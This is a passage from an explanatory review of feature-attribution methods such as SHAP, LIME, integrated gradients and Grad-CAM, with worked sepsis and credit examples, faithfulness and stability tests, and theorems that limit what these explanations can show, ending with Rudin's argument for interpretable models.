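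Integrated gradients and SHAP agree in this case, but they can differ. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and both baselines are zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but they argued that their method is the only one of its type to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It provides four new proofs, each from a different set of axioms and within a restricted class of methods. Both SHAP and integrated gradients therefore have uniqueness proofs but can give different answers, so these proofs can't settle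 which method a hospital should use.

Sundararajan and colleagues tried their method on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The method assigned attributions to a few pixels that looked like lesions, with positive values around the edges of each lesion and negative values inside. The researchers concluded that the network relies mainly on the boundary of a lesion. A specialist might find that useful, but the attributions don't explain why the inside of a lesion should lower the score.

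Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), produces a coarser map. Image networks of the usual convolutional type contain layers of feature maps, which are grids that record where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the last such layer, where the patterns are most like whole objects or parts of objects, and computes

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{heat map}=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

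Grad-CAM starts with the score $y$ for the label that the user wants to explain. It computes the slope of $y$ with respect to each of the $Z$ cells in the $k$-th feature map, $A^k$, and averages these slopes to get the map's importance, $\alpha_k$. It then adds the maps together, weighted by importance, and sets negative results to zero. Finally, it stretches the resulting grid over the original image.

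In a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM can highlight the cat for "cat" and the dog for "dog", while some older pixel-level methods give nearly the same map for both. But Grad-CAM's map had only 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and they concede that such a map does not make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. A radiologist shown a highlighted patch of lung would likewise not know why the network chose a particular label. The map also leaves out regions that counted against the label, and its values do not sum to the output.

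### Choices that change the numbers

The baseline determines what an attribution has to explain. The values of 25 and 35 compare the sepsis patient with somebody who has neither sign. Suppose the hospital compares the patient instead with a population in which half the people have both signs and half have neither. The average risk in that population is 40%, so only 30 points remain to explain, and the standard form of SHAP assigns 12.5 to lactate and 17.5 to blood pressure. Neither pair of numbers is wrong. (In credit, a change of baseline can alter which reasons a lender gives an applicant.)

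When the baseline is a black image, integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any pixel that is already black, whatever its role in the prediction. This matters for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a collapsed lung shows up partly as a dark area without the usual markings. Sarpong and Commey think an all-zero baseline is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one.

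LIME's kernel width matters just as much. When LIME is fitted to all four rows of the sepsis table without a complexity penalty, a very wide kernel weights the rows almost equally and gives coefficients of 25 and 35, but the fitted model puts this patient's risk at 62.5% instead of 70%. A very narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the patient with neither sign, and the coefficients become 40 and 50, the same as the plain gradient. There is no correct width, because a narrow kernel describes small departures from the case and a wide one describes larger departures.

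The user also decides what counts as one input and on what scale to measure the output. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, trained two credit models on 39,239 past loans. Their software split home ownership into four columns (mortgage, own, rent and others), so they had to add four attributions together to get one figure for home ownership. One of the models was a logistic regression, in which contributions add up in log-odds rather than probability. The same contribution can therefore change the probability by different amounts. For example, a contribution of 1 raises a 10% risk of default to about 23%, but a 50% risk to about 73%.

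Decisions like these are one reason why methods often disagree about the same output.

### Interventional and conditional SHAP

When SHAP treats an input as unknown, it must substitute other values for it. Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, takes these values from the reference population without regard to the known inputs. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are likely given the known inputs. The two methods give the same results when the inputs are independent of each other, but inputs in medical or financial records seldom are.

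The two versions of SHAP differ in the population where patients have both high lactate and low blood pressure or neither. When only the high lactate is known, interventional SHAP combines it with the blood pressures of the whole population. Half of those pressures are low, which gives a risk of 70%, and half are normal, which gives 20%, so the average is 45%. The 20% is the model's output for a patient with high lactate and normal blood pressure, although this population contains no such patient. Conditional SHAP gives 70% at this step, because everyone in the population with high lactate also has low blood pressure. The final values are 12.5 and 17.5 under the interventional version, and 15 each under the conditional one.

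Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend interventional SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* with a small example. A model copies its first input, which is 0 or 1, and ignores its second, which always equals the first. If both are 1, the output is half a point above the average. Interventional SHAP gives the whole half-point to the first input. Conditional SHAP gives a quarter-point to each, so the ignored input gets half the credit. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP in the conditional way, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation feasible, which produces the interventional version. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right definition, not just an approximation.

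Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland instead recommend the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur and can exaggerate the importance of correlated inputs. If a standard requires identifying which inputs a model used, the interventional version favored by Janzing and colleagues is the better choice, since conditional SHAP can assign importance to an input the model did not use. But interventional explanations depend partly on how the model behaves on patients or applicants who do not exist. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of widely used tools such as Tree SHAP default to the interventional version.

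Correlated inputs also cause problems in practice. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that SHAP sometimes split the importance between two highly correlated inputs and sometimes gave one a positive value and the other a negative one. This makes a list of top inputs hard to trust, and the study recommends checking the correlations between inputs alongside the list.

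### Exact values and estimates

An attribution is exact if the program computes the quantity in the method's definition without sampling or approximation. Exactness concerns only the arithmetic, so an exact value can still depend on a poor baseline.

Computing Shapley values directly requires the model's output for every group of inputs, and each extra input doubles the number of groups. There are 128 groups for the seven blood values in the German heart-failure prototype and almost 17 million for the 24 variables in the loan models of Geng and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 inputs.

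Tree SHAP avoids this problem for models built from decision trees, which are common in credit and medicine. It uses the trees' branching structure to compute exact Shapley values in a time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The values are exact only for the chosen reference data and method of filling in absent inputs. The calculation is simpler still for linear models with independent inputs, where each SHAP value is the input's coefficient multiplied by the input's distance from its average.

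Kernel SHAP works for any model and usually gives estimates of Shapley values. It fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley formula. The values would be exact if it used every group of inputs, but in practice it samples some of them, so two runs can differ. Another approach samples random orders of the inputs, and halving its typical error takes about four times as many samples. Conditional SHAP requires further estimation because the program must first learn from data which input values tend to occur together.

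LIME's coefficients also vary between runs. Using more altered copies of the input makes them steadier but does not make a straight line fit a curved model any better. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. One explanation for a large image network took around ten minutes.

The plain gradient is exact for most networks, and Grad-CAM has no random step. Integrated gradients approximates its integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the change in output, and to use more points if the totals don't match. Few other attribution methods have such an easy test, but it only detects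 numerical error.

Sarpong and Commey propose that anyone who publishes attributions should report ten items, including the output explained, the baseline, how absent inputs were treated, the number of samples and the method's known failures. A software maker could put most of this in the product's labelling, next to the information the FDA already recommends.

### What an attribution does not claim

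An attribution relates a model's output to its inputs and does not identify causes in the world. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a program's inputs from a person's real features. The inputs cause the output in the trivial sense that changing them changes the result, and interventional SHAP needs no other causal assumption. But in sepsis, lactate often rises because tissues are short of oxygen, so entering a lower lactate value would reduce the model's score without helping the patient.

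In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the gap between SHAP values and causal effects with small simulated systems whose causes they knew. A variable that was an effect of the outcome got a high SHAP value, although changing it would not have changed the outcome. A variable that influenced the outcome only through a second variable got a low SHAP value, although changing it would have had a large effect. Flaxman and colleagues trained a network on simulated data to estimate causal effects instead. On new simulated tables with linear relationships, its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true effects, but this fell to 0.74 when the tables had hidden common causes, a frequent problem in hospital and credit data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) requires the user to supply knowledge of what causes what.

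An attribution is not a recommendation, because it can differ from the effect of changing the feature. In the worked example, low blood pressure has a SHAP value of 35 points, but changing the input to a normal blood pressure would lower the predicted risk by 50 points, from 70% to 20%. Likewise, the bars in a SHAP chart don't measure how much an applicant would gain by fixing each problem. To learn what change would reverse a decision, the applicant would need a counterfactual explanation.

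Finally, an attribution is not evidence that the output is right, because none of the formulas above uses the true diagnosis. If the patient does not have sepsis, the values are still 25 and 35, and they still add up correctly.

Attributions can sometimes be evidence that a model is flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. A person could see at once that the classifier would not work on messages from other sources. If LIME had highlighted sensible words instead, that would have been much weaker evidence in the classifier's favour, because a model can use relevant inputs and still weigh them badly.

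## Tests of whether attributions match the model

Besides faithfulness, researchers test attributions for stability and agreement. An attribution is stable if it barely changes when the user reruns the method or alters the input slightly. Two methods agree if they give similar attributions for the same output. Stability and agreement are easier to measure than faithfulness, because the tester doesn't need to know how the model reached its output. But they are only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since a method that gave the same attribution for every input would be perfectly stable, and two methods can agree on a wrong attribution.

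### Removing inputs and watching the output

The usual tests of faithfulness change some inputs and compare the new output with the old one. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the output when the tester removes the top-ranked inputs, and a large drop suggests that the model depended on them. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only those inputs, so a small drop is better. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions:

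$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $I$ is a randomly chosen change to the input, and $f(x)-f(x-I)$ is the resulting drop in output. The formula gives the average squared difference between the drop predicted from the attributions and the actual drop.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a credit model gives these risks of default for an applicant with a past bankruptcy, a low income and high debts:

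| Inputs kept | Risk |
|---|---|
| all three | 90% |
| low income and high debts | 80% |
| bankruptcy and high debts | 60% |
| bankruptcy only | 60% |
| low income only | 10% |

One explanation gives the bankruptcy as the main reason and another gives the low income. Removing the bankruptcy lowers the predicted risk by 10 points and removing the low income lowers it by 30, so the income explanation scores higher on comprehensiveness. But the risk is 60% with the bankruptcy alone and 10% with the low income alone, so the bankruptcy explanation scores higher on sufficiency.

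An explanation's infidelity score depends on which changes the tester makes to the input. In the sepsis example, SHAP gave 25 points to lactate and 35 to blood pressure, while the plain gradient gave 40 and 50. If the tester removes one sign at a time, the predicted risk falls by 40 or 50 points, so the gradient gets a perfect score of 0 and SHAP gets 225. If the tester also removes both signs together and counts all three changes equally, SHAP does better, scoring 150 to the gradient's 300.

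Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because the measures test different claims, not because of measurement error. Calling a list of reasons "faithful" can mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and the purpose of the explanation has to determine which meaning applies. This is a good defence of using several measures, but it requires the provider to state the claim in advance. Otherwise, the provider can answer a bad score on one measure with a good score on another.

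Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to make attributions add up to the change in output trivially pass a test of whether they do. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the largest error in this sum across 3,240 SHAP explanations was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but this does not measure whether the explanations are stable. A more informative check for LIME is how well its linear model fits the black-box outputs near the case. The median fit in the same study was 0.545, where 1 is perfect, so a typical LIME explanation captured only about half of the variation in the model's outputs there. A fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5.

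### Inputs the model has never seen

Removal tests share the flaw that they can measure the model's response to an unnatural input instead of the importance of the removed feature. If a tester covers the heart in a chest X-ray with a grey square and the output falls, the model may have relied on the heart, or the square itself may have disrupted the output. The model was not trained on such images, so its output on one may have little to do with how it processes real X-rays. The same problem arises with tabular data when the tester replaces one value and creates a combination that no patient has.

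*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adopts a strict definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if it predicts the effects of a given set of input changes within a stated tolerance, and only if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the first condition and removal methods fail the second. That would disqualify most attributions for models in use today. The definition suits the paper's goal of training models that satisfy it, but a hospital that has bought a finished model can't change how it was trained.

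Another remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it performs. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the test examines a new model instead of the one whose output needed explaining.

Despite these problems, removal tests may be good enough to screen out weak methods, even if they cannot rank similarly strong ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Among the methods that explain a particular diagnosis, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout consistently performed best, but which of the two came first depended on the design of the test.

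### Randomising the network

Another test changes the model and keeps the input fixed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is removed. They used trained image networks, including a large one for photographs and small ones for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Starting from the output layer, they replaced the weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, until no learned weights remained. At each stage they compared the new map with the original.

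Maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when parts of the network were randomized, so these methods passed. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without a trained model.

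The results for integrated gradients were mixed. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape was still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the map. But the positive and negative values had become scrambled, which anyone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed. When the researchers took signs into account, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

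In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Some of the saliency maps still highlighted the digit in the image, and an analyst could have mistaken them for maps of a network trained on the correct labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. If a picture contains one object, a map may outline that object whatever the network has learned. The study therefore used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Only one object determined the label for each network, so the correct attribution was known. The saliency methods highlighted that object, and even Guided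 Backprop passed the test.

This is some of the clearest evidence that saliency maps can work, but it comes from a simple setting where the deciding evidence is in one place, separate from everything else. Signs of disease in a lung are often spread out and overlap with normal structures. The original test is still useful for rejecting methods, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can't explain it, but passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

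### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. One recalled a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

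Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods. The COMPAS dataset had risk scores and seven inputs for 4,937 defendants, and the German Credit dataset had 20 inputs for 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has more inputs. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large patches (a correlation of 0.90), while integrated gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient had almost no correlation for individual pixels.

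Random sampling explains little of this, because the researchers used enough samples for the results to stabilize and computed exact Shapley values on the COMPAS data.

Researchers asked 25 people from universities and companies which explanation they would trust when two conflicted, and SHAP was the favourite. About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched the person's intuition, a criterion that selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. A further 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the usual tools for tabular data. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Only two suggested measuring fidelity, the only one of these approaches that directly addresses faithfulness.

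Defenders of attributions can reply that the methods disagree because they measure different things, and the experiments partly support this. The plain gradient agreed with its smoothed version, and integrated gradients agreed with a similar method that multiplies the gradient by the input, but the two pairs disagreed, even about logistic regressions. For a logistic regression, the gradient ranks inputs by their coefficients, while integrated gradients also depends on how far the applicant is from the baseline. If missed payments have the largest coefficient and neither the applicant nor the baseline has any, the gradient correctly ranks missed payments first and integrated gradients correctly gives them zero.

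Attribution methods can disagree because they measure different things, so disagreement is weak evidence that a method is wrong. It is still a serious problem for a loan officer with two conflicting charts, who needs to know what each one measures and which is relevant to the decision. Differences in what the methods measure also may not explain all of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues found that it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regressions.

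### Saliency maps and radiologists' markings

In medical imaging, attributions can be compared with radiologists' markings of where a disease is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on networks that detect ten findings in chest X-rays, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding, and a separate group did the same to show how closely experts agree. The researchers counted a hit when the brightest point of a saliency map fell inside the outline, and they also measured how much the highlighted area overlapped with the outlined area.

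Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its overlap was about a quarter lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. A network could also be good at detecting a finding that its map failed to locate. For support devices such as tubes, the network scored 0.969 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

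Newer networks have not closed the gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) used 520 findings from the same collection of X-rays. Radiologists placed a point inside the reference outline for 89% of the findings. Grad-CAM did so for 58% with an older convolutional network and 38% with a newer vision transformer. Its hit rate with the older network fell to 33% on X-rays from two Vietnamese hospitals. Results varied greatly by finding, and at one American hospital Grad-CAM located an enlarged heart 96% of the time.

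As Saporta and colleagues acknowledge, a miss can mean either that the map misrepresents a network that used the right part of the image, or that it accurately shows the network used another part. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the drain and count as a miss, even though it would usefully warn a radiologist that the network was relying on the treatment. A hit doesn't prove that the map is faithful either. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably accounts for some of the misses on small lesions, but the comparison with radiologists can't show how many. To find out, a tester would need to know what the network used, as in the images with planted answers.

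Which part of the system is at fault matters less to the reviewer. A radiologist who uses the map to find the disease needs it to mark the right place, and it often doesn't.

### Repeated runs and small changes

Recent results in credit show that SHAP can give different top reasons for the same prediction. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on the same model and applicant. Each run drew a different sample of 100 people, whose values replaced the applicant's when SHAP treated an input as absent. In one example from the German Credit dataset, the model confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. In one run, the top reasons were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while in another they were savings, checking account status and credit history.

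That example is extreme for its dataset, where the usual top input ranked first in about 96% of runs. Results were much worse on Give Me Some Credit, a larger dataset with 45,000 borrowers and ten inputs. For a transformer network trained on it, the top input differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons, although the sizes of the attributions changed little. When several inputs have similar attributions, a slight change can reorder them, so a full bar chart might look much the same while a list of the top three reasons changes. Explanations were sometimes unstable even for high-confidence predictions.

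A recent technique that picks a more representative sample of people reduced the figure only from 42.9% to 32.0%. Another approach replaces the sample with the centres of a few clusters, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. But on the same credit data, between 78% and 90% of the resulting explanations had a top three that differed markedly from the one SHAP produced using all the training data.

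A stronger remedy is exact computation, which lenders that use tree models can do with Tree SHAP. This removes the noise entirely, and the lender can then state and defend its choice of reference population. Lenders with other models can at least repeat the calculation. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the explanation varies across several runs instead of presenting a single run. Explaining 9,000 cases once took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case.

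Stability varies across other methods and across the models they explain. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) measured it with an index on which higher scores mean greater stability. LIME's score on German Credit ranged from 0.636 to 0.791 across four kinds of tree model, and LIME was less stable than SHAP throughout. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested neural networks on bank and home-equity loan data. It found LIME and SHAP much less stable than DeepLIFT, an older method that compares activity inside the network with activity on a baseline input, so it left LIME and SHAP out of its main analysis. DeepLIFT's greater stability does not show that it is more faithful to the model.

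Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that refinement cannot fix the instability of post-hoc explanations because they approximate a complex function with a simpler one. Leonelli considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than none. The approximation argument fits LIME well but exact Shapley values less well, since they involve no fitted substitute for the model. Some variation between similar cases is also legitimate. If a model treats an applicant aged 24 very differently from one aged 25, a faithful explanation should change too. Differences between reruns on the same case cannot be justified this way.

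### Text models

Attributions for language-processing models have had mixed results in recent tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model, which are patterns of internal activity separated out with another tool. The study used SHAP to score each feature's importance, then strengthened or weakened the feature directly and measured the effect. SHAP's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured importance, and they did not predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The weights of a simple linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. This test avoids the problem of mangled text, but because it concerns internal features, it does not directly measure how well SHAP ranks the words in a document.

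Retraining can also make explanations worse without lowering the model's accuracy. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a model on 9,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to identify which articles the applicants said a state had violated. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. The model classified cases as well as before and was no fairer, but in all five training runs the words that SHAP ranked highest became less sufficient to reproduce its predictions. A penalty based on randomly shuffled word pairs had the same effect, so the particular stereotypes were not the cause. A court or law firm that had already tested the explanations would need to test them again after such an update.

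### What to measure before relying on an attribution

The right test depends on what the attribution is supposed to show. If a bank tells an applicant that the refusal depended on two factors, it should change those factors and see whether the refusal disappears. If it claims that the two factors were enough for a refusal, it should keep them, vary the rest, and see whether the refusal remains. In both tests, the bank should take substitute values from realistic cases and compare the result with that for randomly chosen factors, because a result that any two factors would produce is little evidence for the attribution.

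The user should repeat the explanation for the same case and record how often each reason reappears. A hospital can also vary a blood value within the laboratory's margin of error. If the model's output barely changes but the main reason does, the doctor should not treat that reason as settled. Users of LIME also need to know how well its local approximation fits the model, and users of saliency maps need evidence that the map changes when the network's weights are randomized. A test that plants a known cause in the same kind of model and data would show whether the method can find it.

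Averages are not enough for a decision about one person, which was Rudin's concern, so a lender would also need results for similar cases. Someone independent would need to check the results, because a dishonest provider can manipulate explanations, as Günther and colleagues note. All these tests require running the model, and some require access to its weights. A hospital or bank can get this access from its supplier, but a patient or loan applicant usually cannot.

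## Proved limits of attributions and the case for interpretable models

A failed test counts against one method on one model, and a better method might pass. Researchers have therefore also studied what a reader could learn from a perfectly computed explanation. Their theorems show severe limits for complex models but are more encouraging for simple ones, which strengthens an older argument that organisations should use simple models in the first place.

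### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues begin with what the reader of an explanation already knows about the model. A patient might know only that the hospital uses some kind of decision tree. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all models that the reader considers possible, $f$ the actual model and $x_0$ the patient's case. The output and the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ narrow the set in turn:

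$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ contains every model that gives this patient the same output. $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ contains only those that would also produce the same explanation.

Ruling out a few models is not enough, because the remaining ones might still behave in all the same ways. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S$ of other cases and compare the combinations of outputs that each set allows on it. An explanation is informative if, for large enough samples,

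$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

where $|_S$ means the outputs on the sample. In words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a combination of outputs that the patient's own output had left open.

A program that explains a 70% risk by repeating that the risk is 70% is perfectly faithful but fails this test. The gradient of a decision tree also fails, because the tree's output is flat between its cut-offs and the gradient is nearly always zero. The reader learns only that no cut-off falls exactly on this patient's values. But if the reader knows that the model is linear, the output and the gradient together determine the whole model.

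The main theorems follow this pattern. (An anchor is a rule that covers the case, such as "income above 50,000 euros and no missed payments", along with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.)

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes | the slopes are limited and can change only at a limited rate |
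| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Counterfactual | any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the counterfactual is certain to be the closest one |
| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |

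The proof for SHAP can be illustrated with two inputs, on a chart of patients with lactate on the horizontal axis and blood pressure on the vertical axis. A vertical and a horizontal line pass through the patient whose output needs explaining. Interventional SHAP fills in unknown values from the population, so it uses only the model's outputs on these lines and its average output overall. If the measurements are fine enough, none of ten other patients will lie on either line. A deep tree can then put a box around each of the ten, small enough to avoid the lines, and give each box any output. It can use other boxes away from the lines to restore the average. The first patient's SHAP values therefore stay the same whatever the model predicts for the other ten.

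A tree with at most three levels of questions has at most eight boxes, so it can't fit ten patients freely, and the chart restricts what it can do. But Günther and colleagues prove that if trees can have unlimited depth, any finite number of explanations remains uninformative, because a deep enough tree can avoid all the crosses.

One of their results concerns additive models, which compute a separate contribution from each input and add the contributions up. SHAP should work best on these models because it recovers each contribution exactly, apart from subtracting its average. It is still uninformative if each contribution can come from a decision tree of any depth. A bar in a SHAP chart shows an input's contribution at one patient's value, and the contribution could be anything at other values. A hospital with such a model could instead publish the curves that show each input's contribution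 across all its values.

### What happens if an input changes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a narrower but common use of attributions, which is to infer whether a small increase in one input raises, lowers or doesn't change the output. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the full change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

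Suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether a higher income raises the predicted risk or lowers it. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising one kind of model and specificity the probability of recognising the other, each taken for the hardest model of its kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, since it gives one half for each. The theorem requires the baseline to include cases outside the small range in question, and the possible models to include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks can reproduce such functions.

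A credit model with income as its only input shows the problem. Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 euros and the baseline applicant earns 20,000. In one model, the risk of default falls steadily from 30% for the baseline applicant to 20% for the actual applicant, and keeps falling at higher incomes. In another, it falls from 30% to 10% at an income of 30,000, then rises through 20% at 40,000. Income gets an attribution of −10 percentage points in both models, because the attributions must add up to the difference in predicted risk between the two applicants. Yet a pay rise would lower this applicant's risk in the first model and raise it in the second.

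An attribution of zero is no more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results, but this does not follow in general. The plain gradient does give the correct effect of a small enough change, although many people consider it the cruder method.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because a linear summary obviously cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. The theorem is more surprising than that, since it applies even to the second credit model, which has only one bend. *Sum-of-Parts* also shows that attributions fail on very simple functions that depend on a group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving one value to the whole group instead.

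### From the theorems to real models

No hospital uses an arbitrary function. A typical boosted model might add up 1,000 trees of six levels each, which is equivalent to a single tree of at most 6,000 levels. SHAP is therefore informative in the strict sense for a reader who knows this limit. But the definition requires only some chance, however small, of excluding something, and a limit of 6,000 levels excludes almost nothing that matters to a patient. Günther and colleagues leave open how much information an explanation carries, so their positive results are weaker than they may sound.

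Their negative results also rest on a demanding standard, since an explanation has to rule out behaviour with certainty. By that standard, a million of the model's own outputs would also be uninformative about its output for the next patient, because a deep enough tree can fit all of them and do anything elsewhere. Testing is still useful because a random sample supports a claim about average accuracy, however irregular the model is. But a reader usually wants to learn from a local explanation how the model treats cases close to this one, and averages do not settle that. A version of the theory based on probable rather than certain conclusions would be a fairer test of explanations, and Günther and colleagues name it as future work.

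Trained models may well be smoother than the theorems allow for, but this helps only readers who know it, so the provider has to tell them. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with debts of 30,000 euros and says that debts of 20,000 would have given a risk of 15%, below its cut-off of 20%. By itself, this describes only one hypothetical applicant. If the bank can also guarantee that the risk never changes by more than one point per 1,000 euros of debt, then the applicant would be accepted with any debts between 15,000 and 25,000. Similarly, a guarantee that risk never rises with income would exclude the second of the two credit models above. But the applicant would then learn from the guarantee which way to change their income, and the attribution would add nothing on that point.

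Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on trained networks, which is better evidence about practice than either set of theorems. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

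A lender who uses SHAP values to advise an applicant on what to change is misusing them, because SHAP was never meant to predict the effects of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. For a model with ten inputs and a known limit on its slopes, they calculate the detection rate for about 20,000 runs, which a bank could complete overnight. These runs would detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms.

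Günther and colleagues consider only tabular data, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful hints for engineers looking for faults.

### Rudin's argument

If explanations are reliable only for simple models, an organisation could use a simple model and do without them. Rudin had argued for this well before these theorems, on three grounds:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to a black-box model.
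2. When the data consist of meaningful variables, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.
3. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

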